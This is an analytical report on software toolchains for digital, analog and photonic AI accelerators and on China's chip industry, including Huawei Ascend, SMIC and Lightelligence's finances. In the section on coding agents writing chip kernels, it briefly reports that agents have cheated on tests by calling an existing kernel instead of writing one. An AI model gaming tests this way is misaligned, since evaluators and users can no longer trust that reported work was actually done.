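Figures for energy per operation apply only once a model runs on the chip. Whether it can run depends on what the hardware can compute, and the work of getting it running depends on how much software already exists. Engineers can write missing software years after a chip is made, but they can't add missing circuits.

A digital accelerator with a general-purpose processor beside its multipliers can compute anything, though slowly. An analog or optical array can only multiply and add, so digital circuits must perform all other operations.

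Most developers write their models in PyTorch, a free software library. Suppose a developer's language model has a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. The results go through normalisation, which rescales them to a standard spread, and then to attention.

### From PyTorch to a digital chip

A compiler turns the PyTorch program into a graph of operations and chooses a number format for each. With 8-bit integers, it might store the weight 0.37 as 74 and keep a scale factor of 0.005 for the whole row. It then cuts the weight matrix into pieces that fit the multipliers, or 256 pieces for an array as large as the one in Google's first TPU. Finally, for each operation, it picks a kernel, which is a short program that engineers have tuned to move data efficiently through that chip.

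Huawei's Ascend AI chips run PyTorch programs through CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software. A plug-in matches each PyTorch operation to a CANN kernel, according to Yu's *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026). CANN's compiler then translates the kernels into instructions for the chip's matrix and vector units (*Ascend to Science*, 2026).

Programming a digital chip doesn't depend on the size of its transistors. The compiler needs the chip's instructions, number formats and memory sizes, so a 28 nm chip with the same instructions as a 7 nm one can run the same kernels, though more slowly. If the older chip has less memory, engineers may have to cut the matrices into smaller pieces. A designer who invents a new instruction set can reuse much less of the existing software.

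Free tools can even help design the chip. *From PyTorch to Calyx* (2025) presents an open-source toolchain that turns a PyTorch program into a digital circuit design. It targets reprogrammable chips, but this kind of logic design isn't tied to one manufacturing process. The toolchain still trails commercial tools in scheduling and hardware use, and it doesn't support training.

### From PyTorch to an analog chip

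Software for an analog chip first has to split a model's operations between the analog arrays and digital circuits. Layers with fixed weights go to the arrays, while attention and normalisation stay digital. Karfakis and Gupta also keep a model's first and last layers digital.

If the chip holds all the example layer's weights permanently, the layer fills 256 arrays of 256 by 256 weights. A conductance can't be negative, so a chip usually stores each weight as the difference between the conductances of two cells (Le Gallo, Lammie and colleagues, 2023, *Using the IBM Analog In-Memory Hardware Acceleration Kit for Neural Network Training*). At two cells per weight, the layer takes about 34 million cells. IBM's 14 nm speech-recognition chip used more than 140 million cells for a model with 45 million weights, or about three per weight, according to *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech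 recognition and transcription*.

Developers usually retrain the model to tolerate noise before they load it. The chip then has to set each cell's conductance. In phase-change memory, as *Memristive In‐Memory Object Detection with 128 Mb C‐Doped Ge2Sb2Te5 PCM Chip* describes, a strong current pulse first resets the cell to low conductance, and further pulses raise the conductance towards its target.

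The software then calibrates each array by running sample inputs through it to choose the range of sums that its ADCs should cover. Many designs use a single range for the whole array, because separate ranges for each column would need reference circuits about as large as the ADC itself. A single range reduces precision for columns with smaller sums. If one column's sums run from −100 to 100 and another's from −10 to 10, a 6-bit ADC that covers the wider range has steps of about 3.1 and can distinguish only six or seven values in the second column.

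Phase-change cells also drift. *Characterization and Programming Algorithm of Phase Change Memory Cells* (Antolini, Franchi Scarselli and colleagues, 2021) studied drift and differences between cells in a 90 nm memory that STMicroelectronics designed for cars. The usual correction multiplies all of a layer's outputs by one number. If a test input gave a sum of 100 after programming and gives 92 a month later, the software multiplies by 100/92. This restores the average, but not the individual cells. Two cells that started at 10 and now stand at 9.6 and 8.8 have effective values of 10.4 and 9.6 after the correction.

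*Memory Is All You Need* (2024) cites evidence that large networks with this correction stay within 1% of floating-point accuracy if developers retrain them for noise. The language models described earlier lost more, at least 2.4 points after retraining.

Arrays that use SRAM and capacitors, including the most efficient analog macros at 28 nm, avoid much of this work. Developers still have to fit each layer to the ADCs and deal with the remaining errors.

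### IBM's analog toolkit

IBM's Analog Hardware Acceleration Kit, or AIHWKit, is a free add-on to PyTorch. IBM describes a function that replaces all of a trained model's fully connected and convolutional layers with simulated analog ones. The kit bases the noise in its phase-change simulation on measurements of a million real cells. Developers can then retrain the model with that noise included.

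IBM's AIHWKit is a simulator rather than a compiler. It estimates how accurate a model would be on analog hardware, but not how fast or efficiently it would run. It can export weights to Fusion, an experimental IBM chip, but IBM still labels the toolkit as beta. According to aihwkit's *Changelog*, the February 2026 release added an example with DistilGPT2, a compressed version of a 2019 language model.

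In 2023, Le Gallo and colleagues compared AIHWKit with four other open-source toolkits. Only three of the five still had active maintainers, and only AIHWKit supported transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The comparison is IBM's own, but Le Gallo and colleagues acknowledge that the field has too many separate tools and no standards.

*XBTorch* (2026), which presents a rival toolkit, notes that AIHWKit relies on Nvidia's CUDA and that a newer version, AIHWKit-Lightning, trains large language models about ten times as fast. An analog chip designer without Nvidia processors would have to adapt this software to other hardware before using it to prepare large models.

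### From PyTorch to a photonic chip

Photonic chips need the same division of work between analog and digital parts, and much more control. A modulator's light output isn't proportional to its voltage, so software can't send a number straight to the DAC. Liu and colleagues report that PACE, a Lightelligence chip with 28 nm control electronics, uses lookup tables to find the right DAC setting for each number. A thermoelectric cooler regulates the chip's temperature.

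Each chip may need its own tables. In *LightIN* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the software for a chip with 40 adjustable interferometers sweeps the voltage on each one and records how the light responds. It then calculates the settings a matrix needs and looks up the voltages that produce them. Heat from one interferometer affects its neighbours, so the software compares the chip's output with a digital model and adjusts the voltages until the two agree.

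A manufacturer can hide these steps from its customers. Lightmatter says that developers program its processor from PyTorch or the similar library TensorFlow, and that models run on it unmodified.

Another option is to put a digital accelerator beside the optics. The product page for Lightelligence's PACE® 2, a card released in 2025, lists a 128 by 128 optical unit with 4-bit inputs and a peak of 32 TOPS. The card's electronic unit has the same peak speed and also accepts 8-bit numbers. Software can therefore send layers that don't suit the optical unit to the electronic one, but the optical unit doesn't contribute to the computation while those layers run.

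### LightCode, a compiler for mixed systems

Tomich, Zhong and Englund (2025), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed *LightCode* to choose which operations should run on a photonic unit and which on a graphics processor. LightCode imports a trained model and uses TVM, an open-source compiler, to turn it into a graph. For each operation, it lists the versions that could run on each device. It picks the combination with the lowest total time or energy, including data transfers and conversions.

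The test simulated two language models processing one prompt at a time, with prompts of up to 1,000 tokens for GPT-2 Small and 4,000 for Llama-7B. Using the photonic unit cut energy use by up to 50% at the longest prompts but didn't save time. The fastest arrangements often kept the matrix multiplications on the graphics processor.

The speed result is unsurprising because the simulated photonic unit has one core that does 20 multiplications per cycle at 9.7 GHz, while the graphics processor has 144 cores that each do 433 operations per cycle at 1.98 GHz. The energy saving depends heavily on assumed values of 0.04 picojoules per MAC for photonics and 0.07 for the graphics processor. Fetching data from external memory takes only 1 picojoule per bit in the simulation, about a third of the estimate for HBM4. The photonic model also leaves out noise, drift and calibration. LightCode shows how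 a compiler can divide the work, but nobody has yet shown it running a language model on photonic hardware.

### A photonic processor with a PyTorch interface

*Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that fits in a standard equipment rack and takes its work from PyTorch. The optical array has nine inputs and three outputs, so it holds 27 weights at a time. Optics did 97.5% of the work for a network that reads handwritten digits and 99% for one that classifies the small photographs in CIFAR-10, and ordinary electronics did the rest.

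| Test | Readings per result | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1 | 91% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 4, averaged | 98.1% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10), 400 images | 4, averaged | 72.0% |

A single reading of a matrix multiplication was off by 19.4% on average. Averaging four readings reduced the error to 10.9% but cut the speed to a quarter. Running only the last layer of the CIFAR-10 network digitally raised the network's accuracy by 6%, because small errors otherwise add up over the hundreds of pieces needed to process that layer's 8,192 inputs.

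Loading a new set of 27 weights takes 62 milliseconds. The CIFAR-10 network has about 212,000 weights, which take roughly 8,500 loads. Loading alone would take about nine minutes, whether the system processed one image or thousands. Meyer and colleagues attribute most of the 62 milliseconds to the control electronics, so better electronics could make loading much faster. Their prototype shows that PyTorch can run a complete network on a photonic chip, but the networks it ran are tiny compared with a language model.

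### When model designs change

New models often need new software even on digital chips. In *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), engineers at Huawei explain that each new family of models brings new forms of attention and new ways of routing tokens to experts. Programmers have to rewrite the kernels for each, and new number formats multiply the work. The chip itself can stay the same. If it lacks a number format, software can usually build it from operations the chip does have, though this is slower.

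On an analog or photonic chip, a new kind of operation has to run on the digital part. Suppose a chip has 100 TOPS of analog arrays and 5 TOPS of digital circuits, and runs a model that needs the digital part for 2% of its operations. If a new model design raises that share to 20%, the same number of operations takes about 3.5 times as long, assuming the two parts never run at the same time. IBM's speech chip has no digital cores, so another processor has to run those operations. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) warns that frequent conversion between analog and digital can also reduce the energy saving.

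Building the new operation in analog form may not solve the problem. In *Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models*, Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2024) designed an analog circuit for attention. It stores a conversation's keys and values as charge in memory cells that are quick to rewrite. But the circuit behaves too differently from digital attention to run existing models directly, so they needed a procedure to adapt a model to it. The adapted model matched the 2019 model GPT-2 without training from scratch.

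### Do two copies of a chip give the same answer?

Two working copies of a digital chip produce identical results when they run the same program in the same order, but two analog or photonic copies don't, because their components differ slightly. Even a single analog or photonic chip can produce different outputs from the same input, because its noise changes from moment to moment.

Chips can differ enough to be identified individually. Zhu, Liu and colleagues turned their chip's response to a set of signals into a string of bits that served as its fingerprint. Repeated readings of one chip differed in 1.7% of the bits, while readings of different chips differed in 50.15%, close to the 50% expected from random bits. The fingerprint is designed to bring out these differences, and calibration removes most of them in ordinary use. On a test with 150 flowers, the calibrated chip classified 93.33%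 correctly, two flowers fewer than the 94.67% achieved in digital training.

A model tuned to one chip's exact errors would be of little use on another. Li, Ferro and colleagues call such computation "mortal" because it is lost when the hardware fails. They avoid the problem by training small digital corrections on the typical noise instead of one chip's errors. Meyer and colleagues did much the same using AIHWKit-Lightning. This lets a manufacturer ship the same version of a model for every copy of a chip, but the answers will still vary.

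That variation makes faults harder to find. Yu recommends checking a new accelerator by comparing its intermediate results, layer by layer, with those of a trusted system. On a digital chip, an unexpected difference points to a mistake. But a software error that shifts results by 2% is easy to miss if every multiplication is already off by 11%, as on the photonic processor in the rack.

### New digital chips also lack software

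Advocates of analog and photonic chips can reply that any new chip, even a digital one, starts with poor software. Yu's experience supports them. His study was about getting two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large mixture-of-experts model, to run on 16 Ascend 910 chips. One version graded other models' answers and the other interpreted images.

The software needed twelve source-code fixes. One mistake had corrupted the model's internal data without producing an error message. Yu had to turn off several features that would have sped up the system. The chips still crashed under load, so a separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. Speed peaked at about four simultaneous request streams, and with six, each stream ran at roughly a fifth of its earlier speed.

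Both models eventually ran correctly. The image model scored 48.0% and 57.8% on two standard tests, at least as good as the reference version. Yu concludes that most of the cost of switching comes from engineering work rather than hardware. The study covers one machine and deliberately difficult models, and later software may have fixed some of the faults. But Huawei has far more resources than a typical new chip company, so a small firm with a 28 nm digital chip could face worse problems unless it stays compatible with existing software.

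AI coding agents may reduce the work of programming these chips, but they have far fewer public examples of kernels to learn from for chips like Ascend than for graphics processors (*AscendCraft*, 2026). *AgenticCANN* (2026) tried to make up for this by giving agents organised information about the hardware, and tested the method on 54 operations.

Gao and colleagues cite large gains from such methods. After one project trained a model on worked examples and feedback from real chips, the share of medium-difficulty kernels that compiled at least once in ten attempts rose from 0% to 95.5%. Another project let agents build on a memory of earlier attempts, which raised the share of correct kernels from 11% to 83%. However, code that compiles can still be wrong, and many tests in the first project used only one input size. Agents have also cheated on similar tests, for example by calling an existing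 kernel instead of writing one. Even so, the trend favours new chips of every kind, since agents can also write compilers and calibration routines for analog and photonic hardware.

### What better code cannot fix

An agent could correct the mistakes Yu found without changing the chip, but software can only reduce random noise by averaging repeated readings. On Meyer and colleagues' processor, the random error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of readings. Cutting it from 19.4% to 3% would take about 42 readings per result, making the chip about 42 times slower. Another error of about 3% would remain, mostly because the chip sets weights inaccurately. Better calibration might reduce that inaccuracy.

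Code also can't enlarge the digital part of a chip, or stop phase-change cells from wearing out when a model requires them to be rewritten often. An agent can write one calibration program for all copies of a chip, but each copy still needs time to run it. Chips with phase-change memory have to repeat part of the calibration for as long as they are in use, because the cells keep drifting.

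## What have companies and countries cut off from advanced chips chosen to build?

Sales and investment add to the evidence from models and prototypes about what a 28 nm chip could do, because they reflect what people with money at stake expect. A company that has built a photonic processor, for example, knows its faults better than outsiders do. But sales also depend on subsidies, software and the alternatives available to buyers.

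The ideal test would be a country that builds AI accelerators on a large scale with nothing better than 28 nm factories, but no country has done this yet. Russia lost access to TSMC in 2022, but its own factories are still well short of 28 nm. China is the main case, but it also has finer processes.

### China's digital route

SMIC makes 7 nm-class chips for Huawei with deep-ultraviolet machines, which can't print such fine lines in one exposure. SMIC therefore splits each of the densest layers into several patterns and prints them one after another. Each extra exposure costs money and adds a chance of misalignment, which lowers the share of chips that work.

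SMIC is still improving this process. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made on N+3, SMIC's newest 7 nm-class process. SMIC had packed the transistors more densely than before, but the chip was still much less efficient than foreign competitors' chips.

Huawei makes up for slower chips by using more of them. Its Ascend 910C combines two processor dies in one package, and its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 of those packages with optical links. Hart (2026), in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, puts the 910C at 60–70% of the speed of Nvidia's H100 when running language models. Matching ten H100s therefore takes 14 to 17 910Cs, or about 30 dies. On a 28 nm process, at the density of Google's first TPU, matching them would take about 65 dies of 800 mm². The comparison is rough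 because the 910C figure is based on running language models and the 28 nm figure on peak speed.

The gap with newer chips is larger. Hart estimates that the 910C has only about a seventh of the 4-bit throughput of Nvidia's B300.

Chinese buyers have moved quickly to domestic digital chips, which had more than half of the Chinese market by July 2026, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). Huawei's Eric Xu then said that Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China, though Huawei conceded that data on Nvidia's share are hard to collect (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026). Hart cites a projection that Ascend alone will have about 60% of the market by the end of 2026. Biren, a smaller Chinese chip company, earned $183.9 million in the first half of 2026, nearly 2,000% more than a year earlier.

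These figures measure sales, not what Chinese factories can produce. Some of Huawei's Ascend chips contain dies that TSMC made before it stopped supplying a Chinese customer whose chips had ended up in Huawei's products. But the suppliers Li says are gaining ground (Huawei, Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon and Hygon) all sell digital accelerators. Lightelligence cites an estimate that photonic chips made up less than 0.5% of China's AI inference chips in 2025.

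### Two digital rivals

In China, a photonic or analog chip with 28 nm electronics has to compete with both 28 nm and 7 nm digital chips. To match the 7 nm chips, it must use roughly one-sixth the energy of 28 nm digital logic. That target may be somewhat easier in practice, because SMIC's 7 nm-class chips are less efficient than foreign ones. The best 28 nm analog arrays come close to the target if the model tolerates their errors, but no measured photonic processor does.

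Advocates can reply that SMIC's 7 nm capacity is limited, whereas China has many 28 nm production lines, so a 28 nm accelerator would add to the country's computing power even if it were worse than a 7 nm one. This is a good argument for using old factories, but it applies equally to 28 nm digital chips. An analog or photonic chip would still have to beat those to justify using the capacity.

Memory could also be scarcer than logic. A data centre operator with a fixed supply of high-bandwidth memory has reason to attach it to the best processors available and use older processors for work that needs less memory.

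### What sells on 28 nm and older processes

Customers buy AI accelerators made on old processes, mostly to run small neural networks in low-power devices. The Chinese company Horizon Robotics introduced Journey 2, a digital chip for driver assistance, in 2019. TSMC makes it on a 28 nm process, and it performs about 4 TOPS at 2 W, close to the efficiency of Google's first TPU. BrainChip's Akida AKD1000, also a digital 28 nm chip, is for sensors and other small devices.

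Analog companies have chosen similar markets. Mythic, an American company, stores weights in flash memory on a 40 nm process. Its M1076 chip peaks at about 25 TOPS, typically draws 3 to 4 W and holds 80 million weights, which suits cameras and drones. Storing TinyLlama's weights would take 14 of these chips. Mythic ran out of money in 2022 and needed new investors to continue. The Chinese company Witmem also uses 40 nm flash, in speech-recognition chips for earphones and watches.

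The models in these devices fit on the chip and rarely change, so analog hardware avoids most of the energy use of loading weights. Sales in this market are consistent with the energy estimates but provide little evidence about large language models.

EnCharge AI has targeted laptops and workstations with capacitor-based analog arrays. Its founders' earlier research included an accelerator on a 16 nm FinFET process, although the capacitors don't need such a fine process. The digital parts of an analog chip benefit from one, so a company with access to a finer process has good reason to use it.

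### China's photonic laboratory and production line

China is also investing in photonics. Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Lightelligence opened a joint laboratory in Shanghai in June 2026, directed by Zou Weiwen. Jiang reported that it will work on chip architectures, optical components, combining photonics with silicon, and algorithms. According to The Next Web, Shanghai officials described coordinated funding from several science programmes.

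Zou's statement that the field still faces fundamental scientific problems deserves weight because he has good reason to promote the field. The laboratory's research plan also suggests that the technology is at an early stage, since it includes finding commercial uses as well as designing chips. The Next Web mentions a reported $295 billion plan for data centres that would run largely on domestic chips by 2028, but photonic processors are too immature to supply many of those chips.

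Another Shanghai Jiao Tong University centre, CHIPX, announced in June 2025 that it had completed a production line for thin-film lithium niobate chips. MERICS puts the line's capacity at 12,000 six-inch wafers a year, more than similar lines in Europe, but calls it a research line.

A six-inch wafer has room for about 33 dies the size of Lightmatter's photonic cores. By a rough calculation, the line could make about 400,000 dies a year if every one worked, enough for 99,000 processors with four cores each. At Lightmatter's 65.5 TOPS per processor, their combined peak speed would equal that of about 4,300 H100s working at 8 bits, or about 8,600 working at 16 bits. Leading AI companies run clusters of more than 100,000 graphics processors.

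Lithium niobate modulators can run much faster than Lightmatter's silicon cores. At ten times the speed of those cores, a year's output of processors from the line would match about 43,000 H100s at 8 bits, but each processor would also need faster converters and much more memory bandwidth. The line could instead make modulators for optical links, which need far less area per product.

### Where Lightelligence earns its money

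Lightelligence is the best commercial test of photonic computing in China. Yichen Shen, who made the 28 nm claim, founded the company, which started out in computing. It listed in Hong Kong on 28 April 2026 and raised HK$2.5 billion under rules for specialist technology companies, according to Cheng (2026) in *Deal Analysis*. KrASIA's *Lightelligence debuts in Hong Kong as optoelectronic computing gains traction* reported that it was worth more than HK$80 billion ($10.2 billion) by the end of the day. That is nearly 700 times its 2025 revenue.

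Most of that revenue came from optical links, which carry data between other companies' chips. Caixin Global (2026) put their share at 79.2% in 2025. The figures for the first half of 2026 come from 杨 (2026), in *曦智科技上市后首次半年报*:

| Revenue, million yuan | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical links | 0 | 47.0 | 84.3 | 60.7 |
| Optical computing | 38.2 | 13.2 | 22.1 | 19.1 |
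| Computing's share | 100% | 22% | 21% | 24% |

Computing revenue fell by two thirds in 2024 but is growing again. In the first half of 2026 it was 19.1 million yuan (about $2.7 million), four times as much as a year earlier, and it grew slightly faster than revenue from optical links. But Biren earned more than 60 times as much from digital chips in the same six months.

Even these sums overstate demand for optical processors. In 2023, 88% of the computing revenue came from development services, such as prototypes and technical support for researchers. By 2025, most of the computing revenue came from product sales, but these included simulation software and a server system whose price covered ordinary electronics as well as photonic cards.

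Lightelligence relies more on public money than on its customers. In 2025 it had 192 million yuan of other income, mainly government grants, compared with 106 million yuan of sales. It spent 479 million yuan on research. Its survival therefore doesn't show that photonic computing can pay for itself, although heavy research spending is normal for a young chip company.

Lightelligence says it changed direction because large-scale optical computing needs a more mature industry, whereas optical links can earn money now and use much of the same technology. 张 (2026), in *光互连点燃业绩爆点 曦智科技上半年收入激增284% NPO有望推升盈利中枢*, describes the strategy as links first and computing later. Lightelligence expects optical and electronic computing to coexist on a large scale only after about 2035. It cites forecasts that photonic chips will make up 20% of China's AI inference chips by 2040.

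### How its processors compare

Lightelligence puts the efficiency of PACE, its first processor with 28 nm electronics, at about 2.38 TOPS/W including the laser. That is almost the same as the first TPU's 2.3, but PACE takes one-bit inputs rather than the TPU's 8-bit ones. With 8-bit inputs, PACE's efficiency would fall to about 0.3 TOPS/W.

PACE 2 can run the image network ResNet-50 and the language model LLaMA 2. Lightelligence gives the chip's area as 600 mm², and its optical unit peaks at 32 TOPS with 4-bit inputs. That is about 0.05 TOPS/mm², at most a fifth of the TPU's 8-bit density.

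Lightelligence's next product, PACE 3, will have a 256 by 256 array. The company is aiming it at decode, where users want short delays. 证券时报's *曦智科技上市后首份财报* reported in August 2026 that Lightelligence had sent the design of its next-generation photonic-electronic chip for manufacture.

Decode is a difficult workload for a photonic chip because most of its energy goes to memory. PACE 3's array holds only 65,536 weights, so a single processor running an 8-billion-weight model would have to refill it about 122,000 times per token. Serving many users in batches would let each refill serve more tokens, and many processors could split the model between them. But PACE 3's success will depend mainly on how well its electronics store and move weights.

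### Lightmatter made a similar choice

Lightmatter can buy electronics on processes that China's companies can't, yet it too has turned to optical links. Chen (2026), in *Lightelligence IPO Surges 383% in Hong Kong Debut*, reports that Lightmatter's Passage chiplet, a small die that sits beside a processor, carried 1.6 terabits a second over each fibre in March 2026. The company claims this is eight times as much as existing products of its kind carry. Chen also reports that Nvidia has committed at least $6.5 billion to photonics companies since March, with optical switches for AI clusters as the first goal.

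Two of the leading photonic computing companies, one under export controls and one not, have found a better market in connecting digital processors than in replacing them. This makes it hard to blame photonic computing's slow progress on a lack of access to fine processes. It doesn't prove that photonic computing will fail, because demand for links is growing so fast that a company might postpone even a promising processor.

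Light does better in links than in processors because a link replaces a long copper wire that wastes energy and limits speed, which makes up for having to turn data into light and back. A photonic processor needs the same conversions, plus precise DACs and ADCs, but it replaces a digital multiplier that already uses very little energy.

### Does photonics escape restricted supplies?

The Next Web suggests that photonics could let Chinese engineers sidestep lithography bottlenecks entirely. That is true at most of the photonic die. A complete product needs much more:

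| Part | What it takes to make | Compared with a 28 nm digital chip |
|---|---|---|
| Photonic die | An older production line | An extra part, though an easy one to make |
| Companion chip | 28 nm logic, design software and licensed circuit designs | Same dependence |
| Lasers | Compound semiconductors, since silicon emits light poorly | An extra supply |
| Packaging | Dense connections between dies, and fibres aligned with the optics | Harder |
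| External memory | The same memory chips | Same dependence |
| Testing | Optical instruments as well as electrical ones | More equipment |

If a photonic chip's companion chip is made on a 28 nm process, it needs immersion deep-ultraviolet lithography machines. The established suppliers are ASML in the Netherlands and Nikon in Japan. China already has many of these machines, so it can make companion chips now. A country without them couldn't make a 28 nm companion chip, so switching to photonics wouldn't get around its lack of machines.

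Photonic chips also need more demanding packaging. In the PACE series, thousands of tiny solder bumps join the photonic and electronic dies, and PACE 2 adds vertical connections through the silicon. An ordinary 28 nm digital accelerator can be a single die in a standard package. Lightelligence also depends on licensed designs, and its spending on them rose fivefold in 2025, to 49 million yuan, partly because of PACE 3.

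China is better placed than most countries to supply the optical parts. MERICS points to China's strength in lasers and in techniques shared with fibre-optic cables. Lightelligence is developing manufacturing rules for its link chips with several Chinese factories, and expects this to reduce its reliance on foreign suppliers. Photonics therefore suits China's industry, but it adds to what a manufacturer needs without replacing any existing requirement.

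### The case for optimism

MERICS and CSIS are more hopeful about Chinese photonics than these sales figures suggest. MERICS expects China to take a leading role because it has the machinery, the related industries, and large AI and quantum-computing sectors that could buy the chips. Western companies such as Intel have struggled to find customers for their photonic inventions. But the MERICS forecast depends on the chips fulfilling their promise, and it covers photonic chips in general, including those for quantum computers, so China could lead in photonics and still run its language models on digital processors.

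Some earlier predictions have not come true. In March 2023 the economist Chen Wenling, quoted by CSIS, said that photonic chips would have over 1,000 times the speed and capacity of silicon ones, and that China would complete a production line that year. CSIS could not establish what became of the line. It thinks photonic chips are unlikely to replace electronic ones soon and expects the two to work together.

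CSIS also warns Washington not to assume that export controls will permanently limit China's chips, since they may push China to invest in alternatives. Its best argument for this is that older processors connected by optical links could outperform newer ones connected by copper if a system spends most of its time moving data. CSIS's example is Lightelligence's Hummingbird, which uses an optical network to connect electronic circuits that TSMC made on a 28 nm process. Lightelligence claimed better speed and efficiency than its competitors on some tasks but did not publish the figures.

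Optical links between chips are a more plausible way for photonics to help a 28 nm designer than optical multiplication. Matching one H100 takes six or seven large 28 nm dies that constantly exchange data. Optical links would reduce the energy used for that exchange, but not for the arithmetic itself, and 7 nm clusters can use the same links. 张 reports that Lightelligence's optical switching system already connects a cluster of several thousand graphics processors, so the company's main contribution to Chinese AI so far has been to make digital chips work better together.
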